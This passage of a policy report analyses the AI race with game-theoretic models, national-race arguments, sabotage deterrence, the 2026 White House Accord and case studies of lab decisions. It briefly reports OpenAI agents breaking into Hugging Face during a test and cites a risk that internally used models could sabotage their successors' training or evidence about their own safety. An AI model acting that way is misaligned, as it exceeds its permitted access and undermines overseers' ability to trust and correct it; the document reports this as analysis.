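Here *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate (how much a lab dislikes waiting), κ is how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25%, κ of 0.075 and π of one half, the minimum reduction is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. An industry under a common rule would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.25%, because it counts all the danger and gains nothing when one lab beats another to the prize.

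How much of the extra risk comes from the commercial contest depends on whether the contest or the externality is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, about 91% of the reduction that a common rule achieves. If the labs already counted all the danger they created, removing the contest would account for only 39% of that reduction. The average of the two shares is 65%. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%, so the externality matters slightly more than the contest.

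One careful lab achieves much less than a rule for everyone. If it cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% of compute to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the common rule would bring. This is still a large benefit for one company to provide, though people usually claim that pausing alone is pointless.

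### Where the numbers come from

Gan's inputs are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios of AI development. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half of their compute on capability research, then sets the strength of the contest at the level that would make them do so. Gan acknowledges that the contest therefore looks strong partly because its strength was chosen to explain the assumed speed.

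The fit fails if the race at full speed would last less than about 13 months, because labs would then not settle on 50% however strong or weak the contest was. It also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%. At 10%, a month's delay would reduce the danger by only 0.63%, and labs would require 0.75% even without a prize. They would therefore go faster than Gan assumed with no contest at all. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are 5% to 10%, though not specifically for a race at full speed. Readers who accept those figures can still expect labs to race, but they can't use Gan's estimate to explain why.

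The common rule in the table also looks too strict to be practical. A lab that spent only 0.06% of its compute on better models would be selling much the same product for years, and Gan's calculation leaves out customers' payments. The rule limited to 12 months' delay seems more practical, and it still lowers the risk by 28 percentage points.

Gan finds that labs would also slow down if each one published all its discoveries immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each lab's research would advance a shared frontier. In reality, labs publish late, keep some work private, and have foreign rivals who would read the results.

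### The argument for a national race

Countries face the same problem with higher stakes, since the loser might fear conquest instead of bankruptcy. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, the case for a national race to AGI depends on four claims: that AGI is feasible soon, that it would give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage, that the country's security depends on who controls it, and that some other country is racing or about to start. The evidence that China is racing is weak, as described earlier.

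Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness* that safety is a reason to race. He wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the United States could use part of its lead to work on making AI safe. It could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

This is the most attractive version of the argument, but it works only if the lead is long enough for the safety work. A country three months ahead can do at most three months of extra safety work before its rival catches up. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes China would not attack first and that the United States could then intimidate or overthrow China's government without unacceptable losses. The plan also assumes that American leaders would want to use the lead for safety. If they didn't, a monopoly on superintelligence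 could help a dictator in the United States.

Supporters of racing also share Anthropic's view that safety researchers need very capable models to study, and add that these models could do some of the research. On this view, slower AI progress would slow safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if models improve twice as fast, researchers have only half as long to work with each generation. Many safety researchers also test whether models are dangerous, which is of little use if pressure to keep racing prevents the developer from stopping when a model is found to be dangerous. And averting some dangers, such as a preventive war, requires negotiations that a better model would not speed up much.

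### The argument against it

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race: losing it, starting a war and losing control of AI. A race makes war more likely partly because AI is harder to count than missiles, so both sides could expect to win. Faster weapons leave less time to think in a crisis, and a government that feared a sudden attack might let machines decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union built a partly automated launch system known as "dead hand". Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, where a conflict between China and the United States was already possible.

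They are less sure that either country would deliberately start a war to stop the other's AI programme. Both have nuclear weapons, and politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is close. Clear signs that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself could change that.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum compare the choices in a simple table. These are one country's payoffs after they lowered the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 to reflect its dangers.

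| | The rival doesn't race | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Not racing | 3 | 0 |
| Racing | 4 | 1 |

Racing still scores higher in both columns, so these dangers alone don't show that a country should hold back. The argument for restraint also needs the premise that a country's own choice affects what its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend the numbers only to rank the outcomes, but if we take them literally, we can calculate how much influence is necessary. Suppose the rival will race with 90% probability if the country races and 40% if it doesn't. Racing is then worth 1.3 on average and restraint 1.8. In general, restraint is better if it lowers the chance that the rival races by more than 33 percentage points.

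That is a lot of influence. It is plausible if the rival has not yet started and would race mainly out of fear, but much less so if the rival wants AGI for its own reasons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure what a country should do if its opponent is certain to race, since human extinction could be far worse than domination by another country.

### When a pause is in a country's own interest

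Roussel and colleagues drop the assumption that losing control is no worse than losing the race. In their model, two countries can each pause or race towards superintelligence. Winning safely is worth 1, and a winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control. They ask how large the harm from losing control must be, compared with the value of winning, before a pause makes sense.

Their formulas give the following thresholds for two equally capable countries. The winner's advantage is 1 if the loser gets nothing and 0.7 if the loser still gets 0.3. Technical uncertainty measures how much the outcome depends on factors other than capability and speed.

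| Winner's advantage | Technical uncertainty | Cost at which pausing is the best reply to a pause | Cost at which pausing is best even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

With the assumptions in the top row, both countries race if the harm from losing control is less than 1.6 times the benefit of winning. If the harm is more than 8.9 times the benefit, both pause without an agreement. In between, each country wants to match the other's choice. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Trust", because both a mutual pause and a mutual race are stable, and the outcome depends on what each side expects of the other.

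The two-player game at the start has no such middle range, because each racer adds its own risk regardless of who wins. In the present model, by contrast, only the winner's conduct affects the danger. A country that pauses while its rival races will probably lose, so the world will face nearly the same danger as if both had raced.

The result can be different when one side is ahead. The leader may pause because it expects to win anyway and has more to fear from an accident, while the follower races because it sees its only chance to overtake. American officials who worry that China would exploit a pause fear this outcome.

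A government that gave much weight to human extinction could easily put its cost above 1.6, so under the model a pause looks less naive than its critics suggest. But leaders act on the danger they perceive. Roussel and colleagues argue that these perceptions are shifting, citing public letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that Britain and the United States founded in 2023. Much of that evidence predates Trump's return to office, and he revoked Biden's main AI safety order on his first day back. Two of the researchers also work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

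### Deterrence by sabotage

Countries that don't trust each other could rely on threats rather than promises. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which rivals would sabotage any country's aggressive bid for dominance through AI. They could start by spying on the project and secretly corrupting its training, then move on to open cyberattacks and finally bomb the data centres. The threat of sabotage is meant to deter every country from making such a bid.

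The game at the start shows how such a threat might work. At a 5% risk, a player gains 19.8 by racing against a cautious rival. If successful sabotage would leave the racer with the loser's payoff of 20, racing is no longer worthwhile once sabotage has more than about a one-in-three chance of success. The threat doesn't have to be certain to work, which is helpful because nobody knows whether cyberattacks could stop a well-defended project.

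Knowing when to carry out the threat is harder. A nuclear attack is obvious, whereas AI improves through many small steps. A country that waited for clear evidence might act too late, but one that acted early could start a war over an ordinary commercial product. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over seemingly harmless activity. Rivals who doubt that a country would carry out its threat have little reason to fear it.

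Sabotage is still likely in any serious race, whether or not anyone adopts it as a policy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI companies can't yet protect their models from the best-equipped foreign intelligence services. A country that expected to fall behind could steal the leader's model or damage its data centres, so racing might not bring the lasting lead that would justify it.

Wang himself held both positions. Less than two months before the deterrence proposal appeared, he told Trump that America must win the AI war. That June he joined Meta to lead its work on superintelligence.

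### Whether an agreement would hold

Supporters of racing have good replies to proposals for a joint slowdown. Inspectors can't easily tell training from ordinary use, and governments may refuse to let foreigners look closely enough to find out. Rendall and colleagues, who favour cooperation, concede that better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. If so, a limit on chips would only delay it.

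Each party would also be tempted to cheat. In Gan's model, a common rule leaves the labs' relative positions unchanged, so a lab that secretly sped up would still improve its chance of winning. The gain would depend on how long it could hide the cheating. With three equal labs and Gan's figures, a secret lead of three months raises a lab's chance from 33% to about 39%, while a lead of a year raises it to 55%. Inspectors who uncovered cheating within a few months could remove much of the temptation. But a country that expected a three-month lead to bring military dominance would still be tempted.

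Delay could also mean more deaths that superhuman AI would have prevented. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.7% of the world's population. Even if superhuman AI would prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay would save more of the people alive today than would die because of it if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. On these grounds, someone who puts the total risk at 1% shouldn't accept a delay of even a year and a half, while someone who puts it at 20% could accept several years, provided researchers used the time well. Counting future generations strengthens the case for delay.

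Some safety measures don't require a treaty. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, since neither side wanted the other to have an accident. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing methods for controlling AI for the same reason. A rival could use some of those methods to make its models more useful as well as safer, but an uncontrolled superintelligence in another country would be as dangerous as one at home.

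### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of six American companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The one-page accord creates no legally binding rules, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*.

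The companies agreed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats.
2. An internal team to check that those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board to oversee the results.

They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and wrote that it might make sense to turn these steps into law over time. They set no penalties, did not promise to publish the audits, and put no limit on how fast they develop AI.

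Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race, because each lab would still gain as much by speeding up. The accord could make the race less dangerous if audits led companies to do more safety work. If every lab raised safety research from 5% of its compute to 25%, the chance of catastrophe in the model would fall from 75% to 54%. However, the labs would respond to the lower danger by raising capability research from 50% of compute to 75%. With the same amount of safety work and a common rule on speed, the risk would be about 4%.

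The accord still has some value. A limit on the pace of AI development would need outsiders who could enter labs and report what they found, and companies used to auditors may accept inspectors more easily. But the accord covers only American companies, and they can admit auditors and still develop AI as fast as they like.

### What companies say about slowing down together

Several companies have supported the idea of an industry-wide limit without adopting one. In May 2023 Altman, Brockman and Sutskever suggested in an OpenAI post that the leading developers could agree to cap how much AI capabilities grow each year, with a new international organisation to back the agreement. Anthropic's conditional offer to slow down and the "Pacing the Frontier" statement, both described earlier, followed in the summer of 2026.

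Amodei went further that September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Basu describes him as the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development, and reports that he signed the accord but told journalists it was only "a start". David Sacks, one of Trump's AI advisers, treated the accord as proof that the companies were already "accepting responsibility" for safety. Zuckerberg's August statement instead supported measures that speed up American innovation and slow down foreign rivals, which would lengthen the United States' lead without slowing the American labs.

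Companies have a legal reason to want the government involved. Competitors who agree among themselves to delay better products could break competition law, and Gan cites a warning from the law firm Crowell & Moring that even the accord's regular standards meetings might raise antitrust concerns. A law that applied to every lab would avoid this problem, and a lab that cheated would face heavier consequences than it would under a voluntary promise.

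Support for a slowdown can be self-interested too. A rule that slowed everyone equally would preserve the current ranking, which helps whoever is ahead. In November, Anthropic had the highest-ranked model. A rule that stopped only the leaders would help those behind. In March 2023, Musk signed a public letter calling for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. OpenAI was then the only company known to have a model that good, and Musk had incorporated xAI earlier the same month.

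## What companies do when their motives conflict

Supporting a slowdown that nobody has arranged costs a company nothing, but withholding a finished model from the market or turning down the Pentagon costs it money immediately.

A company that mainly wants profit will sell whatever customers will pay for, as soon as it can. A company concerned about safety should hold back a dangerous model even if its rivals don't. One that wants to benefit the public would favour cheap, wide access, except where access would do more harm than good. One loyal to its government would give the government what it asks for and keep the technology from foreign rivals.

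### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and declined to sell it to the public. The company described it as "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting weaknesses in existing software, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) reports that only a group of technology companies could use it, through a programme called Project Glasswing. WaveSpeed names 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. About 40 operators of critical infrastructure also got access, and Anthropic later added roughly 150 organisations.

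If Anthropic had enough chips to run the model for everyone, a company seeking only profit would have chosen a general release. Safety and public benefit were both reasons for limiting access to partners, because defenders could repair widely used software before attackers had a similar tool. A company motivated by national loyalty would be expected to put American organisations first, and all 11 partners are based in the United States.

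A shortage of computing power could also explain the limited release. Partners paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Opus 4.7, according to Claude Fast's *Claude Mythos Preview*. That suggests the model was expensive to run. But a company short only of chips could have sold access to the highest bidders. Anthropic and Amazon instead gave priority to companies critical to the internet and to open-source maintainers, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). Many of those maintainers are volunteers.

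Fear that rivals would copy the model explains less. Anthropic had accused three Chinese labs of distilling Claude two months earlier, and a short list of customers is easier to police than the public. But the list included Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which build their own models and which a lab protecting a research advantage would be unlikely to start with. Publicity is harder to rule out as a motive, since OpenAI had drawn enormous interest by withholding a text generator in 2019. On balance, safety best explains which customers got the model, and a shortage of computing power may explain why so few did.

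The restriction was also short. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public nine weeks later, on 9 June, and kept Mythos 5 for vetted organisations. mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* explains that the next pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, were the same model with different safeguards. The public version refuses high-risk requests about hacking and biology or passes them to another model. It cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 60% less than Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales and gained time to build safeguards, but a company waiting for more chips might have followed the same schedule.

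Within a week of the June release, the US government had flagged Anthropic's new models as dangerous. The company took Mythos 5 offline and apologised to customers. It restored access to some American organisations once the government approved, according to the notices collected in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said rivals such as GPT-5.5 could find them without a jailbreak (a trick for getting around a model's safeguards). Dozens of security executives signed a letter agreeing that the ability to find such flaws was normal in a model built to write secure code.

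They may well have been right. But in April Anthropic had decided for itself how dangerous its model was, and in June, when it had a product on sale and a share offering coming up, it argued for less caution than the government wanted.

### A delayed training run and the models labs keep

In its prospectus, Anthropic disclosed another delay. It had put off pre-training, the long first stage of building a model, by more than a month for a new frontier model to better protect the model's weights from theft. The weights are the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) adds that the company warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress and revenue growth.

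The article gives no cost for the delay, but the company's growth allows a rough guess. Revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, or about 14% a month. If a one-month delay had set all of that growth back by a month, the quarter's $17 billion in revenue would have been about 12%, or $2 billion, lower. This estimate is probably too high, because much of the growth came from models already on sale.

Every motive gives a company reason to protect its model from theft, because a thief could remove the safeguards, sell a cheap copy or work for China. The delay therefore shows that Anthropic will make a noticeable sacrifice for security, but profit alone might justify waiting a month. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus understates how much the company would sacrifice for safety. If so, Anthropic may have told investors about the delay that was easiest to defend on commercial grounds.

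Labs also use models internally that are stronger than any they sell. Anthropic and OpenAI were testing such models when they found the weaknesses in cryptography described earlier. A lab may hold such a model back because it needs time to test it, fears its misuse, wants a head start in research or finds it too expensive to run for millions of people.

Keeping a model inside the company stops customers from misusing it but does much less to prevent harm from a model that pursues its own aims. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic expects the risk of sabotage to apply first to systems "extensively used within major AI companies", which could tamper with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their own safety. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any customer was involved.

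Labs use new models for research as early as they can. A lab that mainly feared losing control would limit its own use of a new model as well as its customers' use, so the desire for a research advantage explains labs' internal use of these models better than concern for safety does. However, Anthropic promises to publish a risk report every three to six months, which must cover any internal model that does large-scale research without human help.

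### Promises that companies changed

Several companies have rewritten promises that became expensive to keep.

| Promise | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on advertising | Altman called it a "last resort" (2024) | Advertisements on the free and cheapest plans (2026) |
| Meta on open models | Open source is "necessary for a positive AI future" (2024) | "Careful about what we choose to open source" (2025) |
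| Google on weapons | No weapons or other technology mainly meant to injure people (2018) | Human oversight and "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" (2025) |
| OpenAI on dangerous models | Release only models rated "medium" risk or lower after safeguards (2023) | "May adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (2025) |
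| Anthropic on dangerous models | Not to "train or deploy" them without adequate safeguards (2025) | Will delay if it has a clear lead or if all its close competitors are also careful (2026) |

In May 2024 Altman told an audience at Harvard that he found the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling". OpenAI began testing ads in the United States in February 2026. It promised that the ads wouldn't affect ChatGPT's answers and that it wouldn't sell conversations to advertisers. It justified the change as a way to give more people access, which is a public benefit when most users pay nothing. But people who pay $8 a month for the Go plan also see ads.

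OpenAI needs the money. If advertising earned $10 a year from each of a billion users, that $10 billion would not quite cover the company's adjusted operating loss for the third quarter of 2026. Seeking profit and seeking public benefit would both lead OpenAI to sell advertising, while safety and national loyalty have little bearing on the decision. A better test of its motives will be whether it redesigns ChatGPT to keep people talking longer, which it has promised not to do.

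The motives are a little easier to tell apart in Meta's case. When Zuckerberg defended open models in 2024, he pointed out that Meta's business wasn't selling access to AI. Giving models away lost it few sales and weakened the companies that did sell them. By 2026 Meta was spending well over $100 billion a year on data centres and other assets, and DeepSeek had built versions of its R1 model on Meta's Llama. Muse Spark, the first model from Meta's superintelligence team, was closed when it was released in April 2026, though the company hoped to open later versions.

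Zuckerberg gave safety as the reason for caution, and he had said before 2025 that Meta might stop releasing models if their abilities changed enough. But Chinese labs give away models about three months behind the best, so Meta's decision does little to keep dangerous users from getting similar models. National loyalty could support either policy, since closed models are harder for China to copy and open ones encourage other countries to build on American technology. Commerce seems the most likely explanation, since the decision does stop competitors from building on Meta's work for free.

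Google pledged not to develop AI for weapons in 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the targeting system later used in Iran. When it dropped the pledge in February 2025, Hassabis and a colleague wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together on national security. Five months later Google won a Pentagon contract worth at most $200 million, less than 0.1% of its yearly revenue. Loyalty and the hope of larger contracts could each explain the change. Google may also have made the original promise mainly to keep its staff, in which case it abandoned less conviction than the wording suggests.

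### The weaker promises to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The company replaced this on 24 February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this situation hadn't yet arisen.

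Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build such a model, and the delay lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In the second, all its close competitors can show strong safety measures that Anthropic can't yet match. The first situation will rarely arise while several labs are within months of one another, and the second requires every close competitor to be careful. Anthropic is behaving like a player in the "Trust" game described earlier, where each side is willing to pause only if the other does.

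*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published the same day, defended the change, pointing out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the policy no longer required anything to happen before a release, and worried that a company with no duty to pause would stop making the preparations it would need in order to pause. In April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, but neither statement obliges it to pause.

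In November, soon after the policy changed, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI research, and it released Claude Fable 5.2 the same month. The old policy would have required it to show that its safeguards were adequate before continuing. The new one lets the work continue and usefully requires Anthropic to log and monitor its own AI development, test Claude's behaviour and publish the results.

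A company seeking profit would make this change, but so would one that joined the race for safety reasons, because a lab that believes its presence makes the world safer will see pausing alone as dangerous. Outsiders can't tell from the policy alone which motive led to it.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A difference of hours or days can affect how we interpret these decisions. On the day the weaker pause policy took effect, Amodei met the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, and heard a demand he later refused.

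In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to include "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts.

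The distrust grew that month after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Press reports said Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about the use of Anthropic's own technology in the operation. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether the company might disable its software.

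At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept all lawful uses. Amodei refused on the 26th. He argued that mass surveillance at home was incompatible with democratic values and that current AI wasn't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, an objection that left room for building them later. The next day Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and ordered Pentagon contractors to end all commercial activity with it, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reported. He allowed six months for the handover. The United States went to war with Iran on 28 February, reportedly with Claude still running inside Maven.

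Bloomberg's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) reports that the government normally reserves such a designation for foreign adversaries. The contract at stake was worth only about 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Hegseth's order to contractors was much more dangerous, because Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia sell to the Pentagon, and Anthropic can't run Claude without them. In practice the restrictions were narrower. MeriTalk reported in the spring that defence contractors couldn't use Claude in their Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere.

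The Pentagon had issued two designations under different laws, so Anthropic had to fight in two courts.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocks one designation and the wider ban |
| 8 April | The federal appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend the other designation |
| 27 August | Lin strikes down the first designation |
| 25 September | The appeals court upholds the second by two votes to one |
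| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

Judge Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights by retaliating against it for its criticism. The Pentagon had kept seeking work with the company after calling it a risk, which Lin wrote was not "consistent with a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

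The judges in Washington applied a broader 2018 law that covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product so that it stops doing its job. The majority held that the person needs no bad motive, and that the test depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic said it had no hidden switch for turning Claude off, but the majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour every time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. The majority also thought the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, rather than for its views on AI safety.

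In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson read "manipulate" as covering only subversive and deceptive acts, because the words around it in the law include "sabotage". She warned that any replacement for Anthropic would now have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. The trade association CCIA made a similar complaint about uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

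By 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably rehear it, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until then, the second designation stands. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that in September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October.

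Profit and obedience to the government gave Anthropic reasons to sign, while safety and concern for the public gave it reasons to refuse. Its refusal is the best evidence in this section that the company will accept losses for its principles. Commercial motives could still explain part of the decision, since many of its researchers had joined because of those principles and might have left if it had signed. Customers responded by sending Claude to the top of Apple's American app chart, but Amodei could hardly have counted on that when he risked the company's access to chips.

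### How rival labs responded

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of Anthropic's designation. Altman said the agreement respected the same two limits. But OpenAI had accepted use for "all lawful purposes" and relied on existing law, technical safeguards and its staff's involvement to enforce the limits, whereas Anthropic had wanted explicit prohibitions. After a public backlash, Altman admitted the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added clearer wording against domestic surveillance. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over the agreement.

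xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms. Google signed a classified agreement in April that allowed any lawful government purpose, according to The Information. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported in June that the Pentagon was testing models from all three companies as replacements.

Employees were more willing than their employers to support a competitor. More than 30 people from OpenAI and Google, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, backed Anthropic in a court filing. Microsoft also filed in support, but it sells Claude and so had a commercial reason to help.

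If all four labs had refused, the Pentagon would have had to accept their limits or use weaker models. Because only Anthropic refused, the Pentagon could replace it, and the refusal changed who supplied the military far more than what the military could do. Similarly, when a single lab pauses, others can take its place.

### How pressure reaches a release decision

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei said that business and political pressure would not set the pace of its AI development. That will be hard to live up to. Investors now see the company's growth every three months. After a slowdown like the one in the third quarter, a manager with a better model nearly ready would have a strong reason to release it. Computing bills add to that pressure, because Anthropic has promised to pay about $6 billion a month over the next year even if it has no new products to sell.

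Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation gives its directors some protection. Investors who have read about this status in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) will find it harder to complain later if a model is delayed, but the status doesn't reduce what the delay costs.

Pressure to launch before a rival can shorten safety testing. In May 2024 OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before Google's annual conference. The Washington Post later reported that OpenAI had compressed the main safety tests into about a week to meet the date, and had invited staff to a launch party before the tests were complete. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners, but acknowledged that the schedule had been stressful. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers days to examine a model, down from months. Faster tools may explain part of the change.

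Staff who can easily find another job have some power to resist. Google's employees used that power to win the 2018 weapons pledge. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, left in 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Zoë Hitzig, a researcher there, resigned when the advertising test began. Neither resignation reversed the company's course. Employees also own shares, so a delay costs them money too. They can object only to what they know about. In July 2026 Anthropic reduced the group entitled to see its full risk reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people, though the rest still see versions with few redactions.

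Liability could restrain a lab regardless of what its staff or investors want. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). If California wins, labs will have a financial reason to be careful with unreleased models, which most of the other pressures don't give them.

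Lawsuits work less well against the largest dangers, because a company can't pay more than it has:

expected cost to the company = chance of disaster × the smaller of the damage and the company's value

Suppose releasing a model now carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $10 trillion of damage, and a month of extra work would remove the danger. Society should pay up to $10 billion for that month. A company worth $1 trillion can lose only its own value, so the danger costs it $1 billion on average even if courts always hold it responsible. If the month costs $2 billion in lost sales, as in the rough estimate above, the company loses less by releasing now.

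Laws that enforce companies' own promises can give companies a reason to keep those promises vague. California, for example, can fine a large frontier lab up to $1 million for breaking its published safety plan. Anthropic puts its legal commitments in separate documents from its scaling policy.

### What a few cases can show

A decision is good evidence for a motive only if the company would probably have acted differently without it. In odds, where *A* is what the company did:

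new odds = old odds × (chance of *A* if safety comes first ÷ chance of *A* if profit comes first)

Someone might start out thinking Anthropic is equally likely to put safety or profit first. If a safety-first lab had an 80% chance of restricting Mythos, and a profit-first lab had a 40% chance because chips were scarce and the publicity was good, the restriction raises the odds that Anthropic is safety-first to 2 to 1. If the chances of refusing the Pentagon's terms were 60% and 10%, the refusal raises the odds to 12 to 1. If the chances of weakening the pause promise were 30% and 90%, that change lowers the odds to 4 to 1, or an 80% probability. These inputs are guesses, and someone who thinks a profit-first lab would have feared losing staff by accepting the Pentagon's terms should give the refusal much less weight.

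The cases are also a skewed sample, because companies announce their acts of restraint and rarely mention releasing a risky model on schedule. Anthropic appears so often here partly because it publishes more than its rivals and had to file a prospectus, so the cases are of little use for comparing it with DeepMind or xAI. Several decisions by one management team aren't independent evidence either. Most importantly, the known sacrifices were small compared with what the labs hope to gain. No leading lab has yet given up its competitive position for safety, so nobody knows whether one would.

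| Case | Profit predicts | Safety predicts | Public benefit predicts | National loyalty predicts | What happened | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Wide sale | Defenders first | Repair of shared software first | American users first | Vetted partners only, then a public version in nine weeks | Scarce chips, publicity |
| Delay to protect weights | A short delay at most | Delay | Delay if theft would cause harm | Delay | More than a month's delay | The weights' commercial value |
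| Stronger internal models | Sale, or use in research | Limits on internal use too | Wide access once safe | Sharing with the government | Heavy internal use before release | Time needed for testing |
| ChatGPT advertising | Advertisements | Nothing definite | Free access, perhaps with advertisements | Nothing definite | Advertisements on free and cheap plans | OpenAI's need for cash |
| Meta's closed models | Closed once models are costly | Closed if dangerous | Open | Either | Closed, with hopes of opening later versions | Rivals' use of Llama |
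| Google's weapons pledge | Dropped | Kept | Kept, or replaced by legal limits | Dropped | Dropped | Weaker staff opposition |
| Anthropic's pause promise | Weakened | Kept, unless pausing alone adds danger | Depends on that danger | Weakened, to stay ahead of China | Made conditional on rivals | An honest change of view |
| The Pentagon's terms | Accept | Refuse | Refuse mass surveillance | Accept | Anthropic refused; OpenAI, Google and xAI made agreements | Staff loyalty and reputation |
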